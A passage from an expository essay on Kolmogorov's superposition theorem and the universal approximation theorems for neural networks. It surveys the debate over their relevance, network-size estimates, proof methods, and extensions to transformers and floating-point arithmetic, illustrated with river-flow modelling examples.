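smoothness divided by the number of variables. A high value means a simple class of functions. Vitushkin proved that the functions with a given $\chi$ cannot all be built from differentiable functions with a higher $\chi$. For example, functions of three variables with smoothness 3 have $\chi = 1$. Functions of two variables with the same smoothness have $\chi = 1.5$, so they are not enough to build all of the former. The theorem does not exclude functions of two variables with smoothness 2, for which $\chi$ is again 1. Poggio and Girosi conclude that Hilbert had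 the right intuition and the wrong measure of complexity, because the number of variables alone does not determine how complex a function is.

The ratio comes from counting how many numbers it takes to specify a function to within $\varepsilon$, which is about $(1/\varepsilon)^{1/\chi}$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a Lipschitz function of two variables takes about 10,000 numbers. A Lipschitz function of one variable takes only about 100, so five Lipschitz outer functions, with about 500 numbers between them, cannot be enough for every such target. A function of one variable can take 10,000 numbers if it is rougher, changing by up to $\delta^{1/2}$ over a distance $\delta$. With $n$ inputs the exponent falls to $1/n$, which agrees with Merriman's scale of $h^n$. Poggio and Girosi wrote that little seemed to be known about the smoothness of the outer functions, but this count severely limits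 it for a general Lipschitz target.

The demand for smoothness does matter here, because the outer function is the part a network would have to learn. Most learning methods assume that nearby inputs have similar outputs. The outer function's inputs are addresses on a line, and neighbouring addresses can belong to distant points of the square, as they did with the interleaved digits. A method that smooths between them will mix up unrelated values.

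Hornik and colleagues objected on different grounds. They wanted to know why the networks of the 1980s had been so successful. Those networks used a fixed squashing function, chosen with little regard to the target, and their users added hidden units until the fit was good enough. Kolmogorov's theorem instead fixes the number of units and requires an unknown function for each target. They called it a "theoretically important possibility theorem", but wrote that "it does not and cannot explain the successes achieved in applications". They were right regardless of the dispute over smoothness, because nobody had achieved those successes with Kolmogorov's network.

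### Approximating the formula with sigmoids

All these objections concern exact representation, which ordinary networks cannot provide anyway. Funahashi notes that a network of logistic sigmoids, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, computes an analytic function, one that equals its power series around each point. An analytic function that is zero on an interval is zero everywhere, so no such network can exactly reproduce the flow of a stream that stays dry until the soil is wet enough.

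Funahashi therefore used Kolmogorov's theorem to construct an approximation. Sums of sigmoids can approximate any continuous function of one variable on a closed interval as closely as desired, and the formula contains only functions of one variable and addition. For two inputs and a permitted error $\varepsilon$, the proof first replaces each of the five outer functions by a sum of sigmoids with an error below $\varepsilon/10$. Since the new outer functions are continuous, there is some $\eta$ such that an error of less than $\eta$ in an inner sum changes their values by less than $\varepsilon/10$. The proof then replaces the inner functions by sums of sigmoids accurate enough to keep each inner sum within $\eta$. Each of the five terms now has two errors below $\varepsilon/10$, so the total error is below $\varepsilon$. The result is an ordinary network with two hidden layers. Funahashi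 submitted the paper in May 1988, more than a year before Poggio and Girosi's memo, which cites it.

Two years after the memo, Kurkova (1991), in *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant*, used the same idea to reply directly to Girosi and Poggio. Mathematicians usually construct very rough functions, including Kolmogorov's, as limits of smooth ones. If one stops before the limit, the inner functions are finite sums of sigmoids and therefore as smooth as the sigmoid. The outer function also becomes a finite sum, with adjustable weights, so it has the fixed form that Girosi and Poggio had asked for. Kurkova also observed that the functions in the construction only have to come close to prescribed values on finitely many intervals and stay within bounds elsewhere, which a staircase of steep sigmoids can do.

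*Kolmogorov's Theorem and Multilayer Neural Networks* (Kurkova, 1992) estimates the network's size from this. The proof uses $m$ shifted grids, where $m$ is at least $2n+1$. Each of the $n$ inputs needs a staircase of $m+1$ steps in each grid, so the first hidden layer has $nm(m+1)$ units. A grid has up to $(m+1)^n$ blocks, so the outer staircase needs $m(m+1)^n$ steps, one for each block's address. The network applies this staircase to each of the $m$ inner sums, so the second hidden layer has $m^2(m+1)^n$ units.

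The accuracy also depends on $m$. As in Kolmogorov's proof, a point can lie in the gaps of up to $n$ grids. Each of these grids can add up to $M/(m-n)$ to the error, where $M$ is the target's largest absolute value. The error bound therefore exceeds $\frac{n}{m-n}M$ by an amount that depends on how much the target varies over a distance of $1/m$.

| Inputs $n$ | Grids $m$ | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Guaranteed error is above |
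|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 220 | 12,100 | 25% of $M$ |
| 2 | 23 | 1,104 | 304,704 | 9.5% of $M$ |
| 10 | 21 | 4,620 | $1.2 \times 10^{16}$ | 91% of $M$ |
| 10 | 111 | 124,320 | $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ | 9.9% of $M$ |

For ten inputs, the smallest network the theorem allows has about 12 quadrillion units and an error bound above 91 per cent of $M$. A model that always predicts zero has an error of 100 per cent of $M$. These are upper estimates, and Kurkova expected better ones for special types of function, but wrote that the very large numbers for general continuous functions were no surprise. Nakamura and colleagues called the same estimates "reasonably low", which is hard to defend even for two inputs.

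Kurkova's network also seems much larger than necessary. For a Lipschitz target with $n$ inputs, Schmidt-Hieber counts more than $m^{n+4}$ weights in the network for an error of the order of $1/m$, whereas about $m^n$ parameters should be enough. With two inputs and $m = 10$, that is over a million weights instead of about a hundred.

Kurkova's reply meets both of Girosi and Poggio's conditions and also simplifies training. All the weights except those of the output unit are the same for every target below a given size and steepness, so training only has to find the output weights. This is a linear regression, which standard methods solve directly. But the smallest two-input example above has 12,100 output weights, and a hydrologist with one reading a day would need 33 years of records to have as many readings as weights.

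Kurkova had to give up the two most striking features of Kolmogorov's theorem, its exactness and its fixed number of units. The result is a universal approximation theorem for two hidden layers, when several authors had already proved one for a single hidden layer. Kurkova acknowledged this but defended the longer route on the grounds that the other proofs, which rely on advanced theorems of functional analysis, give little idea of how to construct the network or how large it must be. None of this conflicts with Poggio and Girosi's position. They note in their memo that Vitushkin's results leave the possibility of multilayer approximations completely open, and most of the memo is about finding good ones.

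### One activation function for all targets

A network can combine a smooth, fixed activation function with a small number of units. In 1999, Vitaly Maiorov and Allan Pinkus used Kolmogorov's theorem to prove that there is a strictly increasing, analytic sigmoid with which a network can approximate any continuous function on the $n$-dimensional cube to any accuracy. The network needs only $6n+3$ units in its second hidden layer, each fed by $3n$ units in the first. For ten inputs, that is 63 units in the second layer and at most 1,890 in the first, however small the permitted error.

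Formally, this construction fully answers Girosi and Poggio, since the units are smooth and only numeric parameters change with the target. Successive stretches of the sigmoid's graph contain slightly modified copies of an infinite list of functions, which includes a close approximation to every continuous function of one variable. A unit's weights and bias select the stretch it needs. The information about the target is therefore held in a few numbers instead of the shape of the outer function, and those numbers may have to be enormous or extremely precise. Schmidt-Hieber's main reservation is that this sigmoid is not computable, and that later computable versions become more complex as the permitted error shrinks. So a fixed form with adjustable parameters is not enough to make a network learnable. The construction does not avoid the stronger part of Girosi and Poggio's second argument,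 that the outer function must be as complex as the target.

### Computing the functions

Hecht-Nielsen conceded too much to the critics when he said that the theorem gives no construction. Merriman pointed out in 1990 that Kolmogorov's own proof is constructive, though it uses limits. The difficulty is turning the limits into a program. H. L. Frisch and four colleagues published an iterative procedure in 1989 that converged surprisingly fast in computer experiments. According to Nakamura and colleagues, its weakness is that nobody can tell how many iterations it needs to reach a given accuracy.

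Nakamura and colleagues wanted a single network design with a guarantee for every accuracy. They start from Sprecher's definition of the inner function, which places $\psi(x)$ in a certain interval whenever $x$ lies in a corresponding interval of inputs. A program that computes $x$ to finitely many digits may be unable to determine whether $x$ lies within an interval, however many digits it uses. But for any two numbers $a < b$, it can establish at least one of $x < b$ and $x > a$ by approximating $x$ closely enough and comparing the result with the midpoint of $a$ and $b$. A series of these tests gives upper and lower bounds on $\psi(x)$, and finer intervals bring the bounds as close together as required. They then construct the outer function through repeated corrections like those in Kolmogorov's proof. They describe the algorithms as "very complicated and not yet ready for practical usage".

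Later work by Sprecher, Köppen, and Braun and Griebel produced a correct inner function that is fairly easy to compute. Ismailov thinks this may make practical use possible. Vasco Brattka proved that every computable function of several variables can be represented by a network of Hecht-Nielsen's kind with computable activation functions and weights.

These methods do not solve the modeller's problem, because constructing the outer function requires the target's value at points that the method specifies. The algorithm of Nakamura and colleagues calls a program that computes the target at any such point, to any required accuracy. The hydrologist has only noisy readings, taken in whatever weather occurred. In practice, modellers have to estimate the outer functions from data, and Boris Igelnik and Neel Parikh proposed in 2003 to do so with cubic splines, which are smooth curves made of short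 polynomial pieces. They fitted the inner functions in the same way, so their network no longer rests on Kolmogorov's exact formula.

### The inner function as a deep network

Schmidt-Hieber returned to the dispute to ask why more layers help if one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function. Kolmogorov's theorem seems to offer an answer, since two layers can represent a function exactly and a single hidden layer in general cannot. But on Hecht-Nielsen's reading, one layer of units has to apply a function with infinitely fine detail. Schmidt-Hieber proposes to compute that function with many layers of simple units instead.

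This inner function writes each input in binary and spaces out its digits. A deep network can read off the digits one at a time. It tests whether the number is at least one half, records 1 if so and 0 if not, then doubles the number and subtracts the digit. For $x = 0.6875$, the first test gives 1 and leaves 0.375, the second gives 0 and leaves 0.75, the third gives 1 and leaves 0.5, and the fourth gives 1 and leaves 0. The digits are therefore 1011, which matches $0.5 + 0.125 + 0.0625 = 0.6875$. Each digit takes one layer of three units, which hold the test result, the remainder and the output so far.

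The output of a ReLU unit cannot jump, but the difference of two units makes a steep ramp that replaces the test. If a remainder falls on the ramp, the network gets a digit wrong and may end up at a distant address. This happens only for a small fraction of inputs, so Schmidt-Hieber's guarantee covers average errors, such as the root-mean-square error, but not the uniform error.

The full ReLU network needs $2K+3$ hidden layers to read $K$ digits of each of $n$ inputs and then apply the outer function. For a target with Lipschitz constant $Q$ and largest absolute value $M$, the network's root-mean-square error is at most $2(Q+M)/2^K$. With four digits, the network has 11 hidden layers and the error bound is $(Q+M)/8$. For ten inputs, the first ten hidden layers have at most 40 units each. The tenth has a single unit, which holds the address, and the eleventh has $2^{40}+1$ units, about 1.1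 trillion, to look up the target's value at that address. For two inputs, the eleventh layer has 257 units.

This construction needs far fewer parameters than Kurkova's. The number grows like $2^{Kn}$, which is the best possible rate for Lipschitz targets in general. With two inputs and $K = 4$, that is on the order of 256, while Kurkova's network with $m = 16$ has over 16 million. Most of the reduction is in the inner part, which now needs almost no parameters. The number of parameters in the outer part still grows exponentially with the number of inputs, as Merriman's count requires.

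The construction also does not improve when the target is smoother. Even for a target that just returns its input, the outer function is as rough as for the worst Lipschitz target. Other methods of approximation need far fewer parameters when the target has several derivatives. Schmidt-Hieber leaves open whether a version of the construction could also benefit from this smoothness.

As in Kurkova's network, only the output weights depend on the target. Schmidt-Hieber compares this to pre-training, in which practitioners take a network trained on one task and refit only its last layer for another. The parallel is loose, because the early layers of a pre-trained network have learned features from real data, whereas the early layers here only number the blocks of a grid. Refitting all the layers of a pre-trained network also usually works better than refitting only the last.

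### What remains in dispute

Schmidt-Hieber describes the theorem's relevance to neural networks as "highly disputed", but the two sides disagree about very little mathematics. Kurkova did not claim that anyone could train the exact network, and Girosi and Poggio did not deny that approximate ones exist; they were answering different questions. Kolmogorov's construction is relevant to proving what networks can approximate, and has been used in proofs from Funahashi's to Schmidt-Hieber's. Even for this purpose it is dispensable, since Schmidt-Hieber points to a very similar deep ReLU network, also with numbered cubes and gaps between them, whose designers did not use the theorem.

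Kolmogorov's theorem gives no reason to expect a network to model a river well, and Merriman explained why in 1990. Networks are useful for the special functions of many variables that take little information to specify, perhaps an amount proportional to $n$ or $n^2$. The theorem applies equally to all continuous functions, so it cannot show whether river flow is one of these special ones. The recent Kolmogorov–Arnold networks keep the formula's layout but learn the inner functions as well to suit the target, and the case for them has to rest on other theorems and on experiments. A modeller who uses ordinary sigmoids or ReLUs does not need Kolmogorov's theorem to show that a good approximation exists, because the universal approximation theorems prove it directly for those units.

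## Approximation: what the universal approximation theorems prove

A network whose activation function is the unit step, which is 0 for negative arguments and 1 otherwise, can approximate any continuous function of one input. Let the target $f$ take inputs from 0 to 1 and be Lipschitz with constant $C$, so that moving the input by $\delta$ changes the output by at most $C\delta$. For a permitted error $\varepsilon$, Mukherjee and Talukdar use $m = C/\varepsilon$ units, rounded up, which switch on at $0, 1/m, 2/m$ and so on. The unit at 0 has output weight $f(0)$, and each later unit's weight is the change in $f$ since the previous switching point. At any input $x$, the weights of the units that are on add up to the value of $f$ at the last switching point. Since $x$ is at most $1/m$ beyond that point, the error is at most $C/m \le \varepsilon$.

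The function $x^2$ has a slope of at most 2 on this interval, so $C = 2$ and 20 units keep the error within 0.1. At $x = 0.52$, the last switch was at 0.50, so the output is 0.25, while the true value is 0.2704. The largest error is at $x = 1$, where the output is 0.9025 instead of 1. $C/\varepsilon$ units are enough for every function with Lipschitz constant $C$, but a particular function may need fewer. For $x^2$, five steps are enough if their positions and heights are chosen well.

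The staircase does not carry over directly to two inputs, because a step unit now switches on along a straight line and stays on over the whole half-plane beyond it. We could build a surface from small square blocks if we could multiply steps, since the product of a step in $x_1$ and a step in $x_2$ is 1 in a quarter-plane and 0 elsewhere, but a network with a single hidden layer can only form weighted sums of them. A second hidden layer solves the problem, because the unit $\mathrm{step}(s_1 + s_2 - 1.5)$ is on exactly when both $s_1$ and $s_2$ are. *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (Cybenko, 1989) mentions Cybenko's earlier constructive proof for two hidden layers, but it is harder to prove that one is enough.

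### The theorem of Hornik, Stinchcombe and White

Let $\sigma$ be any squashing function, $d$ any number of inputs, and $\mu$ any probability distribution over those inputs. Hornik and colleagues prove that networks with $d$ inputs and one hidden layer of units that apply $\sigma$ are dense in two senses.

For uniform closeness, take any continuous target $g$, any compact set $K$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$. Some network $f$ satisfies

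$$|f(x) - g(x)| < \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in K.$$

For closeness in probability, take any measurable target $g$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$. Some network $f$ satisfies

$$\mu\{x : |f(x) - g(x)| > \varepsilon\} < \varepsilon.$$

Practically every function that anyone could write down is measurable, including functions with jumps. The flow below the dam with the sudden gate is measurable but not continuous, so only the guarantee in probability applies to it.

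That guarantee is weak because it limits how often the network is badly wrong, but not how large the errors are. The model from the first section, with its spike 0.0003 wide, differs from the target with a probability of at most 0.0003. If the spike's height grew from 100 to a million cubic metres per second, that probability would stay the same, but the root-mean-square error would grow from 1 to 10,000. Hornik and colleagues prove in a corollary that networks can also make the mean-square error arbitrarily small if the inputs stay within a compact set and the target's square has a finite average.

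Another corollary shows that a network can be uniformly within $\varepsilon$ of a target that jumps, except on a set of inputs with probability below $\varepsilon$. For the dam, the exceptions could be a thin band of water levels around the one that triggers the gate. Cybenko proves a similar theorem for classification and points out that it does not determine where the misclassified inputs lie. If the task is to recognise a single closed region, however, he shows that the mistakes can be confined to an arbitrarily narrow strip along its border.

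The ReLU is not a squashing function, because it grows without limit. But $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z-1)$ rises from 0 to 1 and then stays there, so the theorem also covers ReLU networks if two ReLU units replace each squashing unit.

In both senses of closeness, the network may depend on $\varepsilon$. A smaller error can require more units and larger weights, and the theorem gives no upper bound on either.

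### Turning products into sums

The proof starts by allowing the multiplication that a hidden layer lacks. Hornik and colleagues consider networks of the form

$$f(x) = \sum_j a_j \prod_k G(w_{jk}\cdot x + b_{jk}),$$

where $G$ is any continuous function that is not constant. They apply the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a general test for density on a compact set. A family of continuous functions passes if sums, products and constant multiples of its members stay in the family, if for any two points some member takes different values there, and if at every point some member is not zero.

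Networks with products satisfy these conditions. The sum or product of two such networks is another such network. To separate two points $x$ and $y$, choose numbers $a$ and $b$ with $G(a) \neq G(b)$, then choose weights and a bias that send $x$ to $a$ and $y$ to $b$. The last condition holds because a unit with zero weights and a suitable bias has the same non-zero output everywhere.

Now let $G$ be the cosine. The identity

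$$\cos a \cos b = \tfrac12\cos(a+b) + \tfrac12\cos(a-b)$$

turns every product into a sum. For example, $\cos x_1 \cos 2x_2$ equals $\tfrac12\cos(x_1 + 2x_2) + \tfrac12\cos(x_1 - 2x_2)$, which is an ordinary network with two cosine units. So networks with one hidden layer of cosines are dense, without any multiplication.

It remains to replace the cosines by squashing functions. Ronald Gallant and Halbert White had used a squashing function that consists of half a cosine wave. It is 0 up to $-\pi/2$, climbs as $(1 + \sin z)/2$, and stays at 1 from $\pi/2$ onwards. Call it $S$. Then

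$$\cos z = -1 + 2S(z + \pi/2) - 2S(z - \pi/2) \quad \text{for } -\pi \le z \le \pi,$$

and further copies with alternating signs continue the wave over any finite interval. A compact set of inputs only ever needs a finite interval.

A staircase built from any other squashing function can approximate $S$. For an error of 0.1, the paper's construction uses 20 units, each with output weight 1/21. If they are logistic sigmoids, each unit's argument goes from about −6 to 6 while $S$ rises by roughly 1/21, so the unit is almost fully off before that rise and almost fully on after it. The approximation holds on the whole line, even if the squashing function jumps. Chaining the replacements gives uniform approximation, and the version in probability follows because continuous functions can approximate every measurable function in probability.

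### Cybenko's proof by contradiction and Funahashi's integral

Cybenko's proof is nonconstructive and works by identifying what could prevent networks from being dense. The previous sections gave an example. Adding a function's values at four points with alternating signs gave zero for every function of $x+y$ and every function of $x-y$, but $-0.5$ for $x^2$. If each unit in a network takes only $x+y$ or $x-y$ as input, the network's approximation to $x^2$ is therefore off by at least 0.125 at one of those points, since four smaller errors could not add up to 0.5.

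The Hahn–Banach theorem, together with a theorem of Frigyes Riesz, implies that every failure of density has an obstacle of this kind. If the networks are not dense, there is a way of spreading positive and negative weight over the cube, a signed measure $\nu$ that is not zero everywhere, for which

$$\int \sigma(w\cdot x + b)\, d\nu(x) = 0 \quad \text{for all } w \text{ and } b.$$

Cybenko shows that no such $\nu$ exists when $\sigma$ is a continuous sigmoid. As $w$ and $b are multiplied by a growing number, the sigmoid gets steeper and approaches a step, so the positive and negative weights of $\nu$ must cancel on every half-space. They must also cancel on every slab between two parallel planes, because a slab is the difference of two half-spaces. Weighted sums of thin slabs can approximate any reasonable function of $w\cdot x$, including $\cos(w\cdot x)$ and $\sin(w\cdot x)$. The Fourier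 transform of $\nu$ is therefore zero at every frequency, which is true only of the zero measure and so contradicts the assumption that $\nu$ is nonzero.

The four-point obstacle arose because only two directions were available. When the units can use every direction, no arrangement of weights cancels them all. The argument is short and does not require the activation function to be increasing, but it does not construct a network or give the number of units needed. Cybenko also contrasts the theorem with Kolmogorov's, remarking that exact representation by sums of one fixed function is too strong a requirement.

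Funahashi took a more explicit route. Bunpei Irie and Sei Miyake had found, by analogy with computerised tomography, a formula that writes a function as an integral over infinitely many hidden units:

$$f(x) = \int \psi(w\cdot x - w_0)\, c(w, w_0)\, dw_0\, dw,$$

where one can calculate $c$ from the target's Fourier transform. The formula requires the total area under $|\psi|$ to be finite, which rules out sigmoids. Funahashi used the difference of two shifted sigmoids instead, which is a bump. After smoothing the target slightly, Funahashi cut the integral off at finite limits and replaced it by a sum over a grid of values of $w$ and $w_0$. Each grid point contributes one bump, or two sigmoid units, so the sum is a network with known weights. Someone who already knew the target could build it.

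An early report by Funahashi under the same title uses Kolmogorov's theorem to prove the result only for two hidden layers. Any result for one hidden layer extends to more layers by adding layers that only copy their input, but Funahashi regarded such networks as trivial. The journal paper therefore keeps the earlier proof, in which the second layer does more than copy its input, alongside the new one.

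The journals received Funahashi's paper in May 1988, that of Hornik and colleagues in September and Cybenko's in October. The three proofs use very different methods but reach the same conclusion, which suggests that the result does not depend much on the sigmoid. Later work confirmed this.

### Every activation function except polynomials

Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, extended Cybenko's argument to every continuous activation function that is bounded and not constant. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, showed that networks with one hidden layer and a continuous activation function are dense in the continuous functions on a compact set if and only if the activation function is not a polynomial. According to Mukherjee and Talukdar,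 a 1999 survey by Allan Pinkus credits the result to Laurent Schwartz, who published it in 1944. Ismailov (2025), in *On shallow feedforward neural networks with inputs from a topological space*, notes that the 1993 theorem also allows activation functions with some discontinuities.

Polynomial activation functions fail because adding units does not raise the degree of the polynomial that the network computes. If $\sigma(z) = z^2$, every unit computes a quadratic function of the inputs, and so does any sum of units. On the interval from −1 to 1, the closest quadratic function to $x^3$ is $\tfrac34 x$, which is off by 0.25 at its worst points. Two units are enough to compute this function, and adding more cannot reduce the error.

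That every other activation function works is more surprising. The idea is to extract powers of $x$ from it. Take a smooth $\sigma$ and a bias $b$ at which its second derivative $\sigma''(b)$ is not zero. For a small step $h$,

$$x^2 \approx \frac{\sigma(b + hx) - 2\sigma(b) + \sigma(b - hx)}{h^2\,\sigma''(b)}.$$

The right-hand side is a network with three units. Near $b$, the graph of $\sigma$ is approximately a parabola. The subtraction removes the parabola's height and slope at $b$, and the division scales up the curvature that remains. As $h$ goes to zero, so does the error on any bounded interval.

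Higher differences of the same activation function give $x^3$, $x^4$ and so on. The method fails for some power $x^k$ only if the $k$th derivative of $\sigma$ is zero everywhere, which would make $\sigma$ a polynomial. With several inputs, the units give powers of weighted sums, such as $(x+y)^2$, and these combine into every polynomial, as in the formula for $xy$ in the section on Kolmogorov's theorem. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials are dense, so the networks are too. If $\sigma$ has corners, like the ReLU, one first averages many slightly shifted copies of it to get a smooth function.

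Without biases, a network of sines could produce only functions that are zero at $x = 0$ and change sign with $x$, so it could not produce even a nonzero constant. Leshno and colleagues also stress that their theorem fails without biases.

The formula requires large output weights. With $h = 0.01$, the factor $1/h^2$ is 10,000. For the logistic sigmoid at $b = 1$, where $\sigma''$ is about −0.09, the three output weights are roughly −110,000, 220,000 and −110,000. In exact arithmetic, the network is then within about 0.00001 of $x^2$ for $x$ between −1 and 1. But the three units' outputs are all close to 0.73, and they cancel almost completely, so the numerator of the formula is never larger than about 0.00001. Single-precision software rounds each output by up to 0.00000003, and the output weights can magnify this to an error of about 0.01, a thousand times the error in exact arithmetic.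 With a smaller step of $h = 0.001$, the weights exceed 10 million, and rounding alone can cause errors larger than 1. For $x^5$, the factor is $10^{10}$ even at $h = 0.01$.

Nobody would build a network this way, and a trained network may approximate $x^2$ with moderate weights. But the calculation shows that, under the theorem, a network counts as a good approximation even if no ordinary computer could evaluate it.

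### Other families are dense too

The last proof derives the density of networks from the density of polynomials, so it would be odd to use the theorem as a reason to prefer networks to polynomials. Girosi and Poggio (1989) made this objection in *Networks and the Best Approximation Property*, published the same year as the theorems. They call density the Weierstrass property and write that "there is nothing special about sigmoids". Polynomials, sums of sines and cosines, and splines also have this property, as do radial basis functions, whose units respond to the distance between the input and a centre.

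The list also includes families that no modeller would want. In Cybenko's example, each unit is a copy of the same rectangle, moved and rotated but not resized. Sums of these units can approximate any function with a finite integral to within any average error. Lookup tables that divide the rainfall range into equal cells and store one flow for each are also dense, since they amount to the staircase of step units.

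The most extreme example is Ismailov's, in which a single hidden unit can approximate any continuous function of one variable. Its activation function works like the sigmoid of Maiorov and Pinkus, with the list along its graph consisting of all polynomials with rational coefficients, and a shift selects the stretch with a suitable polynomial. If Kolmogorov's inner functions were applied to the inputs first, a hydrologist with three inputs would need only seven such units, and only their seven shifts would depend on the target function.

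The shifts would be enormous. There are about $6 \times 10^{19}$ polynomials of degree five or less whose coefficients run from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.01. Selecting one polynomial from even this partial list might require a shift of twenty digits, and changing the last digit could select a completely different polynomial. Such shifts make this family useless for modelling, even though it is dense with the smallest possible number of units.

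The useful families differ in how accurate they are at a given size, and that depends on the target. The theorem does not establish that either polynomials or ReLU networks are better overall. A polynomial represents $x^2$ exactly, which a ReLU network cannot do. Two ReLU units represent $|x|$ exactly, while even the best polynomial of degree 100 has a maximum error of about 0.003 between −1 and 1.

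### When no network is the best one

Girosi and Poggio proposed a stricter test, the best approximation property. A family of functions has this property if, for every target, some member is at least as close to the target as all the others. Sigmoid networks with a fixed number of units lack it.

Their counterexample has a bell-shaped target, the slope $\sigma'(z)$ of the logistic sigmoid. Two units can form the difference quotient

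$$\frac{\sigma(z + \delta) - \sigma(z)}{\delta},$$

which tends to $\sigma'(z)$ as $\delta$ shrinks. With $\delta = 0.01$ the output weights are ±100 and the error is at most about 0.0005. With $\delta = 0.001$ the weights are ±1,000 and the error falls by another factor of ten. No finite network of sigmoids equals the target, so every two-unit network has a better one with larger weights. The same mechanism produced the huge weights for $x^2$.

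Radial basis functions with fixed centres have the property, which Girosi and Poggio present as an advantage of these networks. The advantage is modest, because radial basis functions lose the property once the centres can move, as Girosi and Poggio acknowledge, and their proof applies to sums of any fixed units. A sigmoid network with fixed hidden weights, like the one Kurkova derived from Kolmogorov's theorem, therefore has it too. A sigmoid network whose weights must all stay below some limit also has it. Without a limit, a modeller can still find networks whose error is as close as desired to the smallest possible, but in practice the search may drive the weights towards infinity. Girosi and Poggio had not explored how often this happens.

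### Outside the box

The uniform guarantee applies to one compact set, chosen in advance. Suppose that set is a box in which rainfall $x_1$ is at most 30 cm. Adding the unit $a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 30)$ to a network changes nothing inside the box, but it changes the prediction for a 35 cm storm by $5a$, where $a$ can be any number. So for every network that achieves the guaranteed accuracy, there are others that are equally accurate inside the box but differ from it by arbitrarily large amounts just outside.

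Enlarging the box extends the approximation only as far as the new edge. On the whole line, any network of squashing units has a worst-case error of at least 1 in approximating $\sin x$, because its output approaches a constant in each direction while the sine keeps oscillating between −1 and 1. A network that always outputs zero already achieves an error of 1. ReLU networks do no better, because their output eventually follows a straight line in each direction.

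Hornik's 1991 paper does give a guarantee for unbounded inputs, including normally distributed ones, but it concerns average error. For any bounded, nonconstant activation function, some network has a mean-square error below $\varepsilon$ over the entire distribution. Extreme storms have little weight in this average because they are so improbable.

Excluding the points where the target jumps does not help either. Hornik considers all numbers between −1 and 1 except 0, with a target that is 0 for negative numbers and 1 for positive ones. The target is smooth on that region, yet every continuous network is off by at least a half near the gap. Excluding the water level that triggers the gate would leave a model of the dam with the same problem.

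### Slopes as well as values

A model can approximate a function's values closely and still get its slope wrong. This matters if a hydrologist wants to know how much the flow would rise with another centimetre of rain, because the answer depends on the slope. The 20-unit staircase is within 0.1 of $x^2$, but its slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps. Smooth models can have the same problem, since adding $0.01\sin(1000x)$ to a model changes its values by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 10.

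Hornik proved that if the activation function is bounded, not constant and has $m$ continuous derivatives, then networks can uniformly approximate any target with $m$ continuous derivatives, together with all its derivatives up to order $m$, on any compact set. The logistic sigmoid meets these conditions for every $m$. Hornik mentions uses in robotics, where movements must be smooth, and in the analysis of chaotic signals. Mukherjee and Talukdar point to more recent results of this type for tanh networks that solve differential equations.

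Here the choice of activation function does matter. A ReLU network that joins $m+1$ evenly spaced points on the graph of $x^2$ has a slope within $1/m$ of the true slope $2x$, except at the bends, where its slope is undefined. But its second derivative between the bends is zero, while that of $x^2$ is 2, and adding units does not reduce this error. A modeller who needs second derivatives, for instance in an equation for groundwater diffusion, should choose a smooth activation function.

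### Transformers

The 1989 theorems concern networks with a fixed number of inputs. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, takes a sequence of items and returns a sequence of the same length. At each position, a step called attention forms a weighted average of information from all positions, and a small feedforward network then processes the result.

Without information about position, a transformer with attention in both directions does not account for the order of its inputs. Swapping two inputs only swaps the corresponding outputs. Such a model of river flow could not distinguish a storm yesterday from the same storm three weeks ago. Chulhee Yun and four colleagues proved in 2020 that transformers can approximate every continuous function with this symmetry on sequences of a fixed length. If each position also receives its own fixed code, they can approximate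 every continuous function on a compact set of sequences. Approximation here means that the average error is small.

The proof resembles Kolmogorov's in that the attention layers give every combination of sequence and position a distinct number, much like the addresses of the blocks, and the feedforward layers then map each number to the required output. The theorem is again one of density. It shows that transformers with position codes can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely, which was not obvious, but it does not explain why they work so well on language.

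### Networks in finite-precision arithmetic

All these proofs assume real numbers with infinitely many digits, and several use weights that grow without limit as the error shrinks. Software uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits and a largest value, but an even stronger statement than these theorems holds for networks that use them.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, consider inputs that are floating-point numbers between −1 and 1. They prove that for every target function, continuous or not, some network returns, at every input, the target's value rounded to the nearest floating-point number, which is the best any program can do. The theorem covers the ReLU, the sigmoid, tanh and most other activation functions in use.

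The result is exact because each input can take only finitely many values. In 16-bit arithmetic there are 30,721 numbers from −1 to 1, so a function of one input is a table with 30,721 entries. With three inputs the table has about $3 \times 10^{13}$ entries, or about $10^{28}$ in single precision. By the theorem, a network can store any such table. A target with no pattern would need a network large enough to store every entry.

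Rounding even makes the identity function, $\sigma(z) = z$, a usable activation function. In real arithmetic, such a network can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. But in single precision, the numbers just above 8,388,608 are spaced one apart, so adding 8,388,608 to 0.3 gives 8,388,608, and subtracting it again gives 0. The same two operations turn 0.7 into 1. The network has computed a step function, and step functions can add up to staircase functions. Hwang and colleagues deduce that programs made only of floating-point additions and multiplications, with no branches or loops, can reproduce every floating-point program that takes finite numbers and eventually stops.

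Floating-point arithmetic can also remove universality. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) shows this for the cosine, the function on which Hornik and colleagues based their proof. Suppose a single-precision network must accept inputs up to about 67 million and also give different outputs for 0 and for the smallest positive number, about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$. The first layer has to distinguish the two, or no later layer can. Its weights cannot be large enough to separate them widely, because the largest inputs would then overflow. Its bias must be tiny, or rounding would erase the difference. The cosine is so flat near zero that both values then round to 1. This failure is harmless in practice, because measurements such as rainfall are not precise to 45 decimal places.

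Park and colleagues also remove two idealisations from the positive result. The order in which a graphics processor adds numbers affects the rounded sum, and library functions such as tanh are often wrong in the last digit. Neither limits what networks can represent. For the usual activation functions, three hidden layers are enough whatever the order of addition, and small errors in the activation function do not break the result.

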